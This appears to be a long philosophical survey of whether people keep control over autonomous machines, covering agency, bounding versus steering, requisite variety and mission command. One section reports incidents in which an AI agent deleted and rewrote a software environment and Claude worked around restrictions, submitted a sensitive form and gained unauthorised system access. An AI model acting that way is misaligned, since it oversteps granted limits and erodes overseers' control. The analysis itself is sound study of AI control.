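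Gransche objects that a machine can direct its behaviour at a goal without having a goal itself, because the goal may be somebody else's. Johnson objects that describing a machine as an agent hides the people involved, and she says the same of talk of machines deciding for themselves. She has a point, because the description that makes the learning thermostat look most like an agent also leaves out the company that wrote its learning rule.

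According to the Encyclopedia, John Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if no other agent directly controls it, if its behaviour looks intentional at a suitable level of abstraction, and if it has a role with duties that it seems to understand. His example is a robot that could do everything a human nurse does. The nursing is better evidence that the robot controls something than the lack of direct control is, because keeping a patient comfortable takes constant adjustment. Nobody directly controls a falling rock either, so the lack of direct control doesn't show that the robot controls anything.

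Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, looks more closely at machines that act under someone else's authority. He ranks kinds of agency by what the agent can do:

1. Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings, like a robot that finds objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
2. Principled agency is doing so within rules, as a footballer does.
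3. Supervised and deferential agency is following rules while an authority watches who can stop the agent or take over.
4. Responsible agency is being able to understand criticism and to defend or change one's conduct in response.

In traffic, at least, a self-driving car has every kind of agency Nyholm describes except responsible agency. It heads for a destination, obeys the rules of the road and defers to its supervisor, but it cannot discuss its reasons. Nyholm wrote this before chatbots could fluently defend what they had done, so his test would now have to distinguish understanding a criticism from producing a plausible answer to it.

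On this account the car does drive, but it does not act alone. Nyholm compares it to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting for herself. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and watches over her, then even if she does most of the work, the two are collaborating, because the parent set the goal. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank, the adult is responsible even if the child carries the gun.

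A car can have more than one such supervisor. In February 2016 a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. After a driver died in a Tesla that May, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks Tesla's response suits a car whose driver is actively supervising it, and Google's suits a car whose makers monitor and update it.

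The comparison with a child works less well for machines that people check only occasionally. Nyholm counts a military robot as supervised if its commanders would stop using it, or its engineers would alter it, when it performed badly. But a parent who inspects the lawn a week later is not supervising the raking. By Nyholm's definition, a munition with no radio link is not deferential in flight, because nobody can stop it or take over. He accepts that his account does not cover machines that people can neither stop nor update. Supervision gives people a share of the control, but the munition steers itself just as well without it, so the machine has some control either way.

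### Capacities that somebody installed

An argument that machines cannot govern themselves because they lack some capacity could fail if engineers later build that capacity into them. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, therefore imagine a robot with every capacity that autonomy could require, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt those supported by the best reasons. They argue that the robot might still not be autonomous, because autonomy also depends on how it acquired these capacities.

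Hakli and Mäkelä arrived at this argument by comparing robots with groups such as companies. A group's members design it to serve their purposes, and it can act only through them, so they never stop controlling it. A robot can eventually act without continuous human control, so this reasoning about groups does not rule out its autonomy, and Hakli and Mäkelä base their argument about robots on the robot's past instead.

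They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who compares people with matching minds and different histories. In one of his examples, Ann is an exceptionally industrious philosopher who works twelve hours a day. Suppose her values are her own, and that manipulators secretly give a colleague exactly the same values overnight. The two would now think and work alike, but on Mele's view only Ann would be autonomous. Applied to robots, the argument runs roughly as follows:

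1. Whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on how it acquired its values and capacities.
2. An agent that acquired them through other people's manipulation is not autonomous.
3. Engineering a robot's values and capacities is manipulation of the relevant kind.
4. So an engineered robot is not autonomous, whatever it can do, and is not morally responsible for its actions.

Hakli and Mäkelä return to this argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), where they also consider whether people and robots could together form a morally responsible agent.

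Compatibilists, who believe that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do, can answer each of the three premises.

They can accept that history matters. Fischer and Ravizza do, since their condition of ownership rules out brainwashing. But autonomy cannot require agents to choose whatever formed them, because nobody chooses their genes, parents or first language. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's related point that controlling a thing does not require controlling every force that acts on it. For example, a footballer who cannot control the wind can still control a free kick by using the wind to bend it into the goal.

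The second premise is plausible in the case of Ann's colleague because she already had values, and the manipulators replaced them without giving her a chance to object. A new robot has no earlier values for its engineers to overwrite, so it is more like a newborn child than a victim of brainwashing. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that never having had a chance to object is no better than losing it overnight, but the child never had a chance to object either.

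Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story that casts doubt on the claim that engineering is manipulation. A soldier's son takes over many of his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to have doubts, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing did not prevent him from governing himself, because he could examine and reject the values he had absorbed. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether anyone could imagine this of a robot. But they later grant, for the sake of argument, a robot that can reflect critically on its values, and such a robot could do what the son did. If its engineers had made some of its values impossible to revise, it would be less autonomous, but the lack of a capacity that the argument was supposed to grant would explain this without reference to the robot's history.

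A robot that judged its own values would still do so by standards that engineers installed. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) holds that a machine with real autonomy must be able to question even its most basic assumptions. To judge those it would need another standard, which it must also be able to question, and so on without end. People face this difficulty too. They begin with standards they did not choose and revise some while relying on the rest. Bellaby says that people can fall back on considerations they have by being human, but they did not choose those either.

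The compatibilist reply does not address the power that makers keep over a machine after they build it. A company may be able to retrain its robot whenever it dislikes the robot's conclusions, whereas parents cannot rewrite their adult son's values. The robot would then govern itself only for as long as the company allowed it. This power threatens the robot's autonomy more seriously than its origins do, and makes the robot more like the groups that Hakli and Mäkelä began with.

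### What goals of its own would require

If having designers does not rule out self-government, it remains to say what a machine would need. Wheeler treats autonomy as control over oneself. He starts from an analysis by Margaret Boden, who identifies three ways in which behaviour can come from the agent itself:

- The agent's own experience has shaped it, so that two machines that were identical at the start come to act differently.
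- It emerges from within and does not follow a master plan. In a well-known simulation of flocking, each virtual bird follows three rules: don't get too close to the birds around you, don't get too far away, and match their speed. None of the rules mentions a flock, but one forms and steers round obstacles.
- The agent can reflect on how it works and change it.

All three come in degrees. Matthias's learning lift would do well on experience and badly on reflection.

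Wheeler thinks full autonomy takes more than this, because a fully autonomous agent must be able to form a plan for its own life and revise it in the light of experience. Explaining what makes a plan the agent's own seems to require a theory of the self. Wheeler suggests a less daunting question, whether a machine could take on new beliefs, desires and values because of evidence. Some researchers think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a method AI systems also use to revise probabilities.

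A made-up case suggests how much Bayesian learning could change a machine. A robot nurse is 70% sure that a patient likes to be woken for his medicine. Patients who like it complain on 20% of mornings, and patients who dislike it complain on 60%. This patient complains. The probability that he likes being woken falls to (0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 44%, and the robot starts to let him sleep. It has changed a belief and a habit, but its goal is still to please patients. Bayesian inference gives the robot a way to learn what patients like, without specifying what would count as evidence that pleasing them is not worth doing.

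Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, describe research on robots whose makers give them only a general goal, such as being curious, and let them discover their own tasks. They still regard the ability to set final goals as hypothetical, partly because artificial agents at the time worked in narrow domains and could not form a general picture of the world. General-purpose AI models have since weakened that reason. Children do not choose to be curious either, so the fact that a robot's curiosity was given to it does not by itself show that the robot controls nothing.

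Pianca and Santucci also report a dispute about whether a very intelligent machine would ever change its final goals. Nick Bostrom has argued that it would not, because changing them would be counterproductive. Wolfhart Totschnig replies that people sometimes reorient their whole lives, and that an agent that came to understand the world better might also see its goals differently. If Totschnig is right, a machine could begin with its designers' goals and end up with others. The new goals would be its own only if it changed them for reasons it could assess, since a fault could change them too.

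### Whether consciousness matters

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that computers are "moral zombies", which may act like moral agents but cannot feel. In her view, a being that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it, and so can be neither autonomous nor accountable.

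Véliz's zombies, machines that behave exactly as conscious agents would but feel nothing, can be used to test whether the other arguments depend on consciousness. Hakli and Mäkelä's does not, since they grant the robot consciousness and still object to its history. Neither do Floridi and Sanders's or Nyholm's, because they look at what a machine can do. Gransche's case is less clear. His main point, that a machine cannot reject its goals, would hold even for one that suffered while it pursued them, but it would be hard to maintain that such a machine had no preferences. Wheeler leaves open whether planning one's life requires consciousness. The compatibilist reply requires it only if there are some reasons that a being without feelings cannot grasp, as Véliz believes of moral reasons.

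Consciousness may therefore determine whether a machine could be a moral agent, but it has little to do with whether the machine controls anything. An autopilot that feels nothing can hold an aircraft at 10,000 metres as steadily as a conscious pilot can.

### Neither the weapon nor its operators

Bellaby argues that a weapon can act autonomously without having autonomy. It may find and attack targets unsupervised, but its code restricts what it can do, so it is not a full ethical agent. Even a soldier under strict orders is freer, because military training is not built into a person as code is built into a machine. The soldier can always refuse an order, and should refuse an unethical one.

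Responsibility therefore stays with people, mainly the commanders who deploy the weapon and the politicians who authorise it, but Bellaby does not infer that they can control what they are responsible for. No programmer can foresee every situation a weapon will meet, so designers turn to machine learning, which extrapolates from known cases. The less a situation resembles those cases, the more the weapon's response is a guess. Its operators are then responsible for an attack they could neither predict nor interrupt. Bellaby calls the soldier who presses the launch button causally insignificant, because refusing would not affect what the machine decides.

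This account goes slightly too far in saying that neither the weapon nor its operators have control at the moment of attack, because the weapon does control its flight and aim, perhaps very well, in the limited way that a thermostat controls a temperature. But nobody controls whether the attack still goes ahead. The operators could judge whether it should but cannot act on their judgement, and the weapon, which could break off, cannot judge when to do so outside the circumstances its designers provided for.

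Bellaby thinks a weapon with full autonomy would be useless to an army. Once it was free to reconsider its values, it might conclude that killing its owners would do less harm overall, or that hunger and disease were more urgent than the war. Wheeler is more hopeful about autonomous machines in general. He suggests that a machine able to reflect on how its actions affect sentient beings might do less accidental harm, provided that empathy for people shaped its plans. Both may be right, since the ability to make better moral decisions could make a machine less useful as a weapon.

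### When full control would be wrong

Bellaby, like most writers on autonomous machines, treats a loss of human control as bad. Nyholm points out that the value of control depends on who controls whom or what. People admire self-control, and a gymnast's command of her body, partly for their own sake. But they condemn one adult's complete control over another, of which slavery is the extreme case.

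Control over some AI systems may be a form of self-control. If a police force pursues its goals through software, the software could count as an extension of the force's own agency, and controlling it would be a virtue in the organisation. A person who lost control of such a system would be a little like someone who got drunk and lost control of a car.

Robots that look human are more troubling. In August 2021 Elon Musk presented plans for the Tesla Bot, a human-shaped robot that would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. Nyholm asks readers to imagine the same plan for a robot like Erica, Hiroshi Ishiguro's lifelike imitation of a woman. He doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, so he does not think that controlling Erica would wrong her. He worries instead that complete control over such a robot would symbolise complete control over a person.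 But leaving the robot uncontrolled might be dangerous, so he advises against making humanlike robots without a strong reason. If people do make them, he thinks the owners might show that they find this kind of control distasteful.

One objection is that even considerable control over another human being is often acceptable. A surgeon has it over an anaesthetised patient, and a parent has it over a toddler. If such control is not always wrong, a representation cannot be wrong merely because it represents control over a person. Nyholm already makes an exception for children, so he could reply that he means control over a mature adult who has not agreed to it. He would then have to explain why a robot that fetches the shopping represents a slave rather than a willing employee. It can also be acceptable to represent something that is wrong, as films about slavery show.

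The objection works only if the robot merely represents a person. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza take seriously the possibility that a robot might become a person, and Nyholm grants that people could owe a robot with a humanlike mind the same consideration they owe each other. If compatibilists are right, being designed by engineers would not count against it. Its makers would then have to justify keeping the power to retrain it at will, though they might need that power to protect themselves from it.

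## Whether limits set in advance amount to control

People who think that autonomy only moves human control elsewhere assume that shaping a machine beforehand is a way of controlling it. That assumption covers very different cases. Someone who buries a boundary wire around a lawn can be fairly sure that a robot mower will stay on the grass, but doesn't know which way it will turn next.

### Bounding and steering

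Bounding rules out some outcomes in advance, and steering selects among those that remain. The wire bounds the mower, which turns round whenever it senses the wire and otherwise wanders more or less at random. Nobody steers the mower, and the owner doesn't mind, because any route that stays on the lawn will get the grass cut in the end.

A hedgehog on the lawn changes this, because some routes inside the wire now pass over the animal. Hedgehogs mostly come out at night, so the owner can add another limit by running the mower only during the day. This protects most hedgehogs without the owner knowing where they are.

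A person can steer a machine before it acts. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C picks one temperature hours ahead, and an officer who aims a guided bomb at a bridge picks one target before releasing it. In both cases a device makes the corrections, but towards an outcome that a person selected. Bounding can also happen while a machine is operating, as when a city closes a street to driverless taxis that are already on the road.

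Limits set in advance amount to steering if they are tight enough. An officer who sends a munition to search an area they know contains only one radar has also chosen its target. If the area contains six radars, the officer has left open which one the munition will attack. How much the officer steers by choosing the area therefore depends on what is inside it, which they may not know and which may change after launch.

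Much of the disagreement about whether people control autonomous machines comes from these two uses of "control". The Defense Science Board meant bounding when it answered fears of "uncontrolled action" by pointing to the limits that designers write into software. Scherer, who reserved the word for real-time intervention, meant something much closer to steering, as did Sparrow when he complained that an officer's orders influence an autonomous aircraft without determining what it does.

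If control is the ability to bring something into a chosen state and keep it there, setting limits can count as control. Being on the lawn is a state, and the owner reliably keeps the mower in it, though without controlling where on the lawn it is. Both sides could accept that description, and they would then have to argue about whether the differences a limit allows matter to anyone.

Some ways of shaping a machine's behaviour set no limits on it. Training a driving system on millions of hours of careful driving, for example, makes careless driving less likely but doesn't rule it out or determine any particular manoeuvre. The premise is too broad if it counts every influence of this kind as control. Still, changing the odds can matter a great deal, and for some weapons it is most of what people can do.

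### A 2% error rate

Suppose a searching munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy radar truck 2% of the time, independently for each vehicle it examines. With 5 civilian vehicles in the area, the chance that it identifies all of them correctly is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 10%. With 50 vehicles, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

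A commander who knows these figures can greatly reduce the risk. If there are 50 vehicles on the roads at noon and 5 at three in the morning, launching at night cuts the risk from 64% to 10%. Getting it below 5% would require an area with no more than two vehicles. If the manufacturer reduces the error rate to 0.2%, the risk with 50 vehicles falls to about 10%, the same as with 5 vehicles at the old error rate.

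These limits reduce the number of people exposed to the danger, but they don't let anyone choose which vehicle the munition hits. Launching at night doesn't make the vehicles still out any easier to recognise. If the munition examines a family's car at three in the morning, the chance of a mistake is 2%, the same as at noon.

Whether limits set in advance are enough depends on what the control is for. A commander who is comparing two weapons, or deciding whether an attack is worth the likely harm, mainly needs to know and limit the total risk. But a commander who wants to spare a particular ambulance has to know where it will be and move the boundary to exclude it. Otherwise, something has to recognise the ambulance when the munition gets there, just as something would have to recognise that a radar crew has just begun to surrender.

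A commander who controls the risk can also give only a partial answer to the family of someone the munition kills. The commander can explain why they accepted a 10% risk, but not why the munition hit this car, because nobody decided that. Simpson and Müller would accept the explanation if the robots posed less risk than human soldiers and as little as the technology allowed. Sparrow, who wants someone to be answerable for each death, would probably find it inadequate.

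The commander also needs an accurate estimate of the error rate. If dust raises the rate from 2% to 10%, the risk with 5 vehicles is about 41%, four times what the commander meant to accept. The mistakes may not be independent either. A sensor might fail completely on 2% of days and work perfectly on the rest. The chance of at least one mistake would then be 2% with 5 vehicles or with 50, so launching at night would not lower it, but testing the sensor beforehand might. Setting limits controls a risk only if the people setting them know roughly where the risk comes from.

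### Requisite variety

How much a fixed set of rules can achieve depends partly on how many situations the machine must handle and how many responses it has. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, worked out a mathematical limit called the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

Suppose the wind can push a delivery drone any whole number of metres, from 1 to 12, to the right of a doorstep. The drone can correct by moving 2, 6 or 10 metres to the left. If it picks the best correction each time, these three responses reduce the twelve possible disturbances to four outcomes: the drone lands 1 metre to the left of the step, on the step, or 1 or 2 metres to the right.

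Any set of three corrections would leave at least four possible landing places. Under any one correction, each drift leads to a different place, so two drifts can end in the same place only if the drone corrects them differently. At most three drifts can therefore share a place, and twelve drifts need at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 places. With twelve corrections, the drone could land on the step every time.

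The calculation assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same. This assumption can be relaxed if the surroundings absorb some of the disturbance. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online introduction to the principle, calls this buffering and writes the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, expressed as logarithms, and K is the buffering. For the drone, twelve winds and three corrections give a minimum of 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. If a hedge sheltered the doorstep so that the twelve winds produced only six different drifts, K would be 1 bit, and three well-chosen corrections could reduce the outcomes to two.

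The law gives only a minimum, and a badly informed machine will do worse. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that a system must be able to choose an appropriate action as well as have many available. If the drone couldn't sense the wind and chose among its three corrections at random, it could land anywhere from 9 metres left of the step to 10 metres right. On the other hand, several outcomes may be acceptable. A customer who is happy to find the parcel within 2 metres of the door doesn't need a drone with twelve corrections.

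Someone who thinks people keep control of autonomous machines can use the law to explain why handing over a task may increase that control. An operator watching through a slow video link might have time for only three different corrections, while the drone can make twelve. If the operator chose the doorstep, the extra corrections serve the operator's purpose, and more parcels arrive where they should. A defensive gun helps a ship's crew in the same way, since it can respond to missiles that would arrive before the crew could react.

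The law also supports people who think control is lost. A munition that can only attack or keep searching chooses between the two by a fixed rule, but a radar it finds may be beside a school, may have changed hands, or may be a decoy. If the rule treats all of these like an ordinary enemy radar, nothing in the munition prevents the differences from affecting who gets hurt. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe a similar weakness in early programmed machines, which entered a "rule blind zone" and had to rely on human judgement when conditions changed beyond what their rules covered.

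Liu and Xu also describe how airliner autopilots turned people from operators into adjusters who set boundaries. That supports the idea that setting boundaries can be a serious form of control. But an airliner has pilots on board who can take over when the autopilot reaches a blind zone, while nobody can take over a munition that has no radio link.

Both uses of the law seem correct. A machine's extra responses add to a person's control if the machine selects them to serve that person's purpose, but Ashby's inequality doesn't cover whose purpose they serve.

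### Setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues include requisite variety in a broader account of control that starts from what people want to achieve. They argue that people are in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and can reliably achieve them. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway. A lottery winner didn't control the win, because no honest player can win reliably.

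Whoever sets the goals may be a person, a company or a country. They pursue the goals through a "system", which can be as simple as a thermostat or as large as the Apollo programme, with its 400,000 workers. According to Chin and colleagues, being in control has four requirements:

1. Whoever is in control can keep setting goals, and can change or drop them when circumstances change.
2. The system has a working control loop, which senses, decides and intervenes.
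3. The system has requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
4. The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals they are meant to serve.

A failure of any of these reduces control. In their example, a delivery company's drivers decide how to drive its lorries, and the company influences them through routes, rules and bonuses. If a driver steals a lorry and its cargo, the driver still controls the lorry, and its brakes and steering still work. The company has lost control of the delivery only because the driver's goals conflict with its own.

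Goals also come in levels. Operational goals are immediate and fairly procedural, tactical goals support longer-term strategic ones, and ideals, such as a company's mission, are above them all. A tourist stuck in traffic may lose control of catching a flight but still have the holiday by booking a later one, while a tourist who refuses to change plans may lose both. Separately, control can belong to an individual, an organised group or humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues therefore want anyone making a claim about control to specify who has it and at what level.

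Applying their requirements to the searching munition gives different answers for a single attack and for a long campaign:

| Requirement | One attack | A campaign of many attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | Only until launch | Between launches |
| Control loop | Runs inside the munition | Includes people, if they inspect the results |
| Requisite variety | Attack, keep searching or break off | Also another weapon, area or hour, or no attack |
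| Alignment | Depends on the target description | People can correct a bad description |

Limits set in advance can be part of a larger control loop in which people revise them after each attack. During a campaign, for example, people who inspect the results may notice that dust is causing mistakes and stop launching in dusty weather. For a single attack, however, the commander has to get the limits right the first time, and control over the campaign does not help the people in a car that the munition has wrongly identified.

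Limits can also reduce control. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in operation (its effective variety). Rules that keep a machine in line with people's goals often reduce its effective variety. A car forbidden to cross the centre line won't drift into oncoming traffic, but it also can't swerve across the line to avoid a child who runs into the road. The designer has to decide which failure is worse, often without knowing how common either will be.

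The account's boldest claim is that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Chin and colleagues argue that commanding a particular thing isn't necessary for getting what one wants, since a shepherd can move a flock with a dog without directing each sheep. Nor is it sufficient, since a farmer who can't cook will go hungry however good the harvest is. By this reasoning, a city with enough spare lorries, drivers and warehouses could stay in control of its food supply even if it couldn't dictate what its logistics software did.

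This claim is convincing when the AI is one means among several, but less so when the AI could interfere with the alternatives. The shepherd directs the dog rather than each sheep, and if the dog started attacking the flock, she would have to call it off or shut it away. Chin and colleagues themselves describe an extreme case in which AI systems create more disturbances than any human institution can handle. People would then need some power over the machines, even if only to keep them away from whatever they might damage. Keeping them away would be bounding, so the claim seems to hold for direct control but not for every kind of control.

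Requiring only attainable goals also raises a difficulty, because people could stay in control by wanting less. A tourist who gives up on the holiday and plans a quiet weekend at home can achieve that goal. Distinguishing levels of goals deals with this case, since she has still lost control of the higher goal of going abroad. But ideals can shrink too, and citizens who gradually stopped wanting a say in how they were governed might achieve all their remaining goals. It would be strange to say they had lost no control. It would help to ask what people would have wanted if more had been possible.

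### When limits do not hold

A limit set in advance gives people control only if it holds, and some limits are much more dependable than others. A munition with fuel for two hours at 150 km/h cannot fly much more than 300 km, no matter what its software does. A mower's boundary wire is less dependable because it works only while it carries a current and the mower responds to it. A written instruction to an AI system works only if the system follows it.

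A limit can keep working while a machine learns, provided that engineers keep it outside the part that learns. For example, a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes can hold whatever the rest of the lift's program learns. A limit that engineers train into the program is more fragile, because further training may weaken it. Regular tests may catch this, but the system can change between tests. Chin and colleagues describe a similar gap when a patrolling security guard sees an entrance once every three minutes, which leaves an intruder about two and a half minutes to get in.

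AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software and websites, are harder to bound because they can do so many different things. An agent that can take 20 kinds of action at each of five steps has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. If its engineers forbid the 1,000 they know to be dangerous, more than 99.9% remain, including any dangerous ones nobody thought of. Permitting only 1,000 sequences they have checked sets a much tighter bound, but the agent may then be unable to do the jobs they wanted it for. In terms of Ashby's law, the agent's actions are now the disturbances, and the engineers may have too few rules to deal with them.

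Sometimes a limit set in advance has no effect on the machine. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that promised a passenger a discount in 2022. This was against the airline's policy, but the policy didn't constrain the chatbot. In December 2025 an AI agent deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon's cloud business, which led to an outage of more than 13 hours. According to Chin and colleagues, Amazon had inadvertently given the agent the authority to do this. An agent can therefore do serious damage without crossing any limit if people set the limits in the wrong place.

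In other cases the machine gets past a limit that does exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases involving its AI model, Claude, from tests and everyday work at the company. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data, and in others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in those incidents Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection but had one because of a set-up error.

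If an agent can work around a restriction, the restriction at best makes some outcomes less likely, as careful training does. People who mistake it for a firm limit will think they have more control than they do. Where Claude worked around a restriction that protected another organisation's data, that organisation also lost some control over who could reach the data, although it had no say in how Anthropic used Claude.

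Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This is a blunter limit, and probably a more dependable one. Like the hedge by the doorstep, it removes many disturbances at once, so nobody has to foresee each of them. It relies on engineers to make sure the connection is off, rather than on Claude to follow an instruction. The drawback is that a test without the live web is less like the conditions in which people use the model.

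By Chin and colleagues' standard, Anthropic lost control of particular actions but kept enough control to tighten the limits afterwards. It could do so because someone found out what had happened and the first failures did little harm. The cases don't establish how often such limits fail, but they give a reason not to rely on an untested limit where a single failure would be very harmful, since tightening it afterwards would be too late.

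## Whether commanders and supervisors can control autonomous machines

Relying on limits set in advance is less risky if somebody stays involved while the machine works. That person may be a commander, who gives the machine a task and lets it decide how to do it, or a supervisor, who watches the machine and can interrupt it. Armies have always depended on people who act out of their commander's sight, and some writers think machines could do the same without any loss of human control. Most driving automation on sale relies on supervision instead. The car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible.

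### Mission command

Mission command is a way of running an army in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but not how. It goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command, although Western armies practise it in different ways. Such an order gives the subordinate the commander's intent (the purpose of the operation and the result it should produce), constraints such as places to avoid or risks not to take, and freedom to choose the method.

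Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge until dark so that a convoy can cross the river, and not to fire towards the village on the far bank. That afternoon the lieutenant learns that the convoy will use a ford two kilometres upstream. She cannot reach the captain by radio, but she knows why she was holding the bridge, so she moves her platoon to the ford. If the captain had told her only to stay on the bridge, she would have spent the rest of the day guarding the wrong place. Australian doctrine calls this independence "disciplined initiative" and makes it a duty.

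In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" conflicts with autonomy, in human teams as well as in machines. They propose replacing the goal of meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". A commander would give a machine their intent in a form it can process, and the machine would act by itself within set bounds and perhaps pass parts of the job to other machines. They take the phrase from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who proposed that commanders write directives for a weapon beforehand, as patients write instructions for their future medical care.

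Their practical reasons are that constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and slows a machine to the speed of the person watching it. They also find it paradoxical to deploy an autonomous machine and then restrict it so that somebody can supervise everything it does.

These are good objections to constant supervision. But Hepworth and colleagues see a conflict with control only because they define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the power to intervene. Mission command is a form of indirect control. A captain who reliably gets convoys across rivers by giving such orders controls the crossings, much as a passenger controls a car through a chauffeur. The word "control" is also worth keeping because someone can have command without it. A general whose army has stopped obeying still has command on paper, so knowing who commands a machine isn't enough to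 tell whether it will do what that person wants.

### Soldiers and machines compared

In 2020 Robert Bunker assessed, for the Association of the United States Army, which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. Hepworth and colleagues revise his answers:

| Principle | What it asks of a subordinate | Bunker's answer for machines | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | To trust the commander and earn the commander's trust | No | No |
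| Shared understanding | To grasp the problem, the purpose and the risks | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | To act for the purpose behind the order | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | To achieve a result without instructions on how | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | To solve unforeseen problems within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
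| Risk acceptance | To take the risks the commander has accepted | Yes | Yes |

They agree with Bunker about trust. A commander can have confidence in a machine that has proved reliable, but the machine can't trust the commander in return. They upgrade four of the other answers, based largely on a story about an imaginary vehicle.

In the story, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious, and enemy missiles keep rescue aircraft away. The commander assigns an uncrewed ground vehicle to take him to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, one partly under trees, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander picks the second, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks for a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then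 a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour around it would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the news arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

The story explains the proposal well, but it can't show that a real machine would cope, because Hepworth and colleagues chose the ending. They say that the vehicle is fictional and that researchers have not yet defined or measured the machine's side of shared understanding. Their revised answers are more useful as a list of abilities that engineers would have to build and test.

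The detour also raises a doubt about how much the commander controlled. On a journey expected to take an hour, the limit would have allowed 3 extra minutes and the vehicle would have taken just over 4, a difference that hardly matters. But the vehicle exceeded the limit because it gave more weight to the commander's broader purpose, and by the time the commander approved the detour, it was too late to stop it. If somebody had programmed that priority and the commander knew about it, the commander had in effect set a looser limit for times when the radio failed. Otherwise, the limit was only a suggestion. That may be acceptable for an ambulance, but it would be alarming if an armed vehicle left its permitted area because the enemy had moved outside it.

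### Command without understanding or answerability

A human driver who discovered halfway to the hospital that her patient had died might turn back for another casualty, because she would know the point was to save lives. An autonomous vehicle told to deliver that patient under cover might carry on to the hospital. Current AI models are often good at working out what people want from a loosely worded request, so a future vehicle might turn back too. The commander's control depends much more on how reliably the vehicle acts as someone who understood the purpose would act than on whether it has any inner grasp of that purpose.

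The commander needs grounds for expecting the vehicle to act that way. With a lieutenant, those grounds include a shared language, similar training and perhaps years of working together, but with a vehicle they are mostly test results. Familiarity can even mislead soldiers. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays near the platoon sergeant. The soldiers may think it has bonded with the sergeant, when a quirk in its reward function makes it favour the most familiar beacon. If they count on its loyalty, they may wrongly predict what it will do when the sergeant changes beacons.

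A commander who sends an autonomous vehicle instead of a lieutenant loses a second person who is responsible for how an order is carried out and might object to it. A lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order, and she has a reason to be careful because she may have to explain herself to a court martial if she exceeds her orders. Engineers may be able to build similar restraint into the vehicle, and it can keep a fuller record of what it did than most lieutenants would, but it can't be held responsible as she can.

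Australian doctrine lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, making decisions and leading. The first four can apply whether a commander gives orders to a lieutenant or to a vehicle. Only leading seems to require a human follower. Giving orders to a machine is therefore still command, in a more limited form, and the commander has control only to the extent that the machine carries out the commander's intent.

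### What a commander controls when the weapon decides

The US Army holds commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) asks whether a commander can be responsible in a similar way for an autonomous weapon. Matthias and Sparrow had argued that the commander cannot be, because the commander lacks control over the machine's decisions. Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, but argues that the commander has enough.

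On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order the commander can give for which two things are true:

- If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time controls whether the bombing happens. Suppose the commander instead tells the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakenly bombs surrendering soldiers. The commander did not control that bombing, because in similar situations the weapon would have attacked something else, or nothing. But the commander did control whether the region contained a weapon that might bomb someone, which Himmelreich calls a "probabilistic outcome". He concludes that the commander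 controls the risk of harm but not the particular harm.

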